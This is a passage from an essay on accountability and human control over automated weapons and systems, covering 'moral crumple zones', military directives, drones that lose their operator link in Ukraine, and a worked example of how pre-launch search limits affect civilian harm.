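A low standard of control creates a problem of blame as well as safety. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an accident, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator had little control over what the automated system did but was the nearest human to the failure, so blaming the operator protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it.

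Her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* discusses Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At the plant, a light indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, and operators reasonably took this to mean it was shut, but it had stuck open. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

The safety driver in a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona was in a position closer to the supervisor's. An Uber test car was driving itself when it struck and killed a woman crossing the road. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but found no basis for charging the company. The driver was clearly inattentive, but the company had given one person the job of watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, which people are known to do badly.

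The rules on autonomous weapons do little to prevent this. The Geneva text says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, so a government cannot blame the software, but the text does not specify which person is responsible. The easiest person to blame is the one who had a stop button and did not press it. The American directive places a duty of care on the people who authorise and direct the use of a weapon as well as those who operate it. Senior reviews also record who judged the weapon fit for use, but for exempt air-defence systems that record is a procurement document stating that no senior review was needed.

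Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. The captain of the USS Gettysburg, for example, decided to fire despite signs that the aircraft were friendly. The Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand fits the idea better, because commanders had set up the combination of modes that turned an order to prepare into a launch. A fair inquiry would ask whether the person had the information, time and means to prevent the outcome. If any was missing, it should next examine whoever designed the job or chose the settings.

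### Weapons with no link to an operator

So far the supervisor has had a working connection to the weapon, but in Ukraine the enemy often attacks that connection first. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides. Most of these drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, and they usually crash or drift off course if jamming, terrain or distance breaks it. A mission with one small attack drone can also take three to six people. Both problems give armies a reason to let the drone finish the mission alone.

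It is less clear how far they have gone. According to CSIS, software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine in Ukraine, but nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. CSIS says Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U, but elsewhere in the same paper it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" has a looser meaning in the second, perhaps one that covers choosing and attacking a target but not planning the whole mission.

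A human may still have chosen the target when a drone loses its link to the operator. If the operator picks out a vehicle before the link breaks and the drone only follows it, the operator has made the choice, although nobody can call off the attack if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance. No human chooses the target if the drone searches an area and picks a vehicle itself. Some crews keep the link by flying drones on fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot disrupt, but the cable limits their range and movement.

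The Pentagon's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be built so that, if communications failed, they could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. The 2023 version drops that sentence. A drone meant to choose its own targets after losing its link now counts as autonomous. A lethal version would need senior approval or a waiver, because the exemption for supervised defence doesn't cover a weapon that nobody can supervise. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or request further input when it cannot finish an attack as intended, but without a link it can only stop.

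Nothing about the supervisor's alertness, skill or display matters once such a weapon is out of contact. The remaining control lies in the limits that people set before launch, and an invented example shows that some limits do more than others. Suppose a drone attacks the first vehicle it classifies as military. There are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and it mistakes 1% of them for military ones. There is one military vehicle per ten square kilometres, and it recognises 80% of those. If the vehicles are scattered at random, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle while searching an area *A* is

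P = f / (f + t) × (1 − e^(−(f + t)A))

where *f* is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre that it would wrongly attack (0.02) and *t* is the number of military vehicles that it would rightly attack (0.08).

| Limit set before launch | Attacks a civilian vehicle | Attacks a military vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Search 10 square kilometres | 13% | 51% |
| Search 1 square kilometre | 2% | 8% |
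| Search 10 square kilometres with a twentieth of the civilian traffic | 0.7% | 55% |

Shrinking the area makes attacks on both military and civilian vehicles rarer, but one attack in five still hits a civilian vehicle. A smaller area lowers that share only if the commander already has reason to think that a military vehicle is there. Choosing a place with few civilians cuts the share to about one in 80 without reducing the military effect. Of the limits that the ICRC proposes, the one on circumstances therefore lowers the share most in this example, and its effect depends entirely on how well the commander knows the area.

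The commander, rather than the supervisor, now needs situation awareness. The commander must have it before launch and must predict how the situation will change over the whole flight. A road that was empty at noon may be full of fleeing people by two o'clock, and nobody can update the drone. A 20-minute limit on the search would leave less time for the commander's picture to become wrong, though it would not keep the picture accurate.
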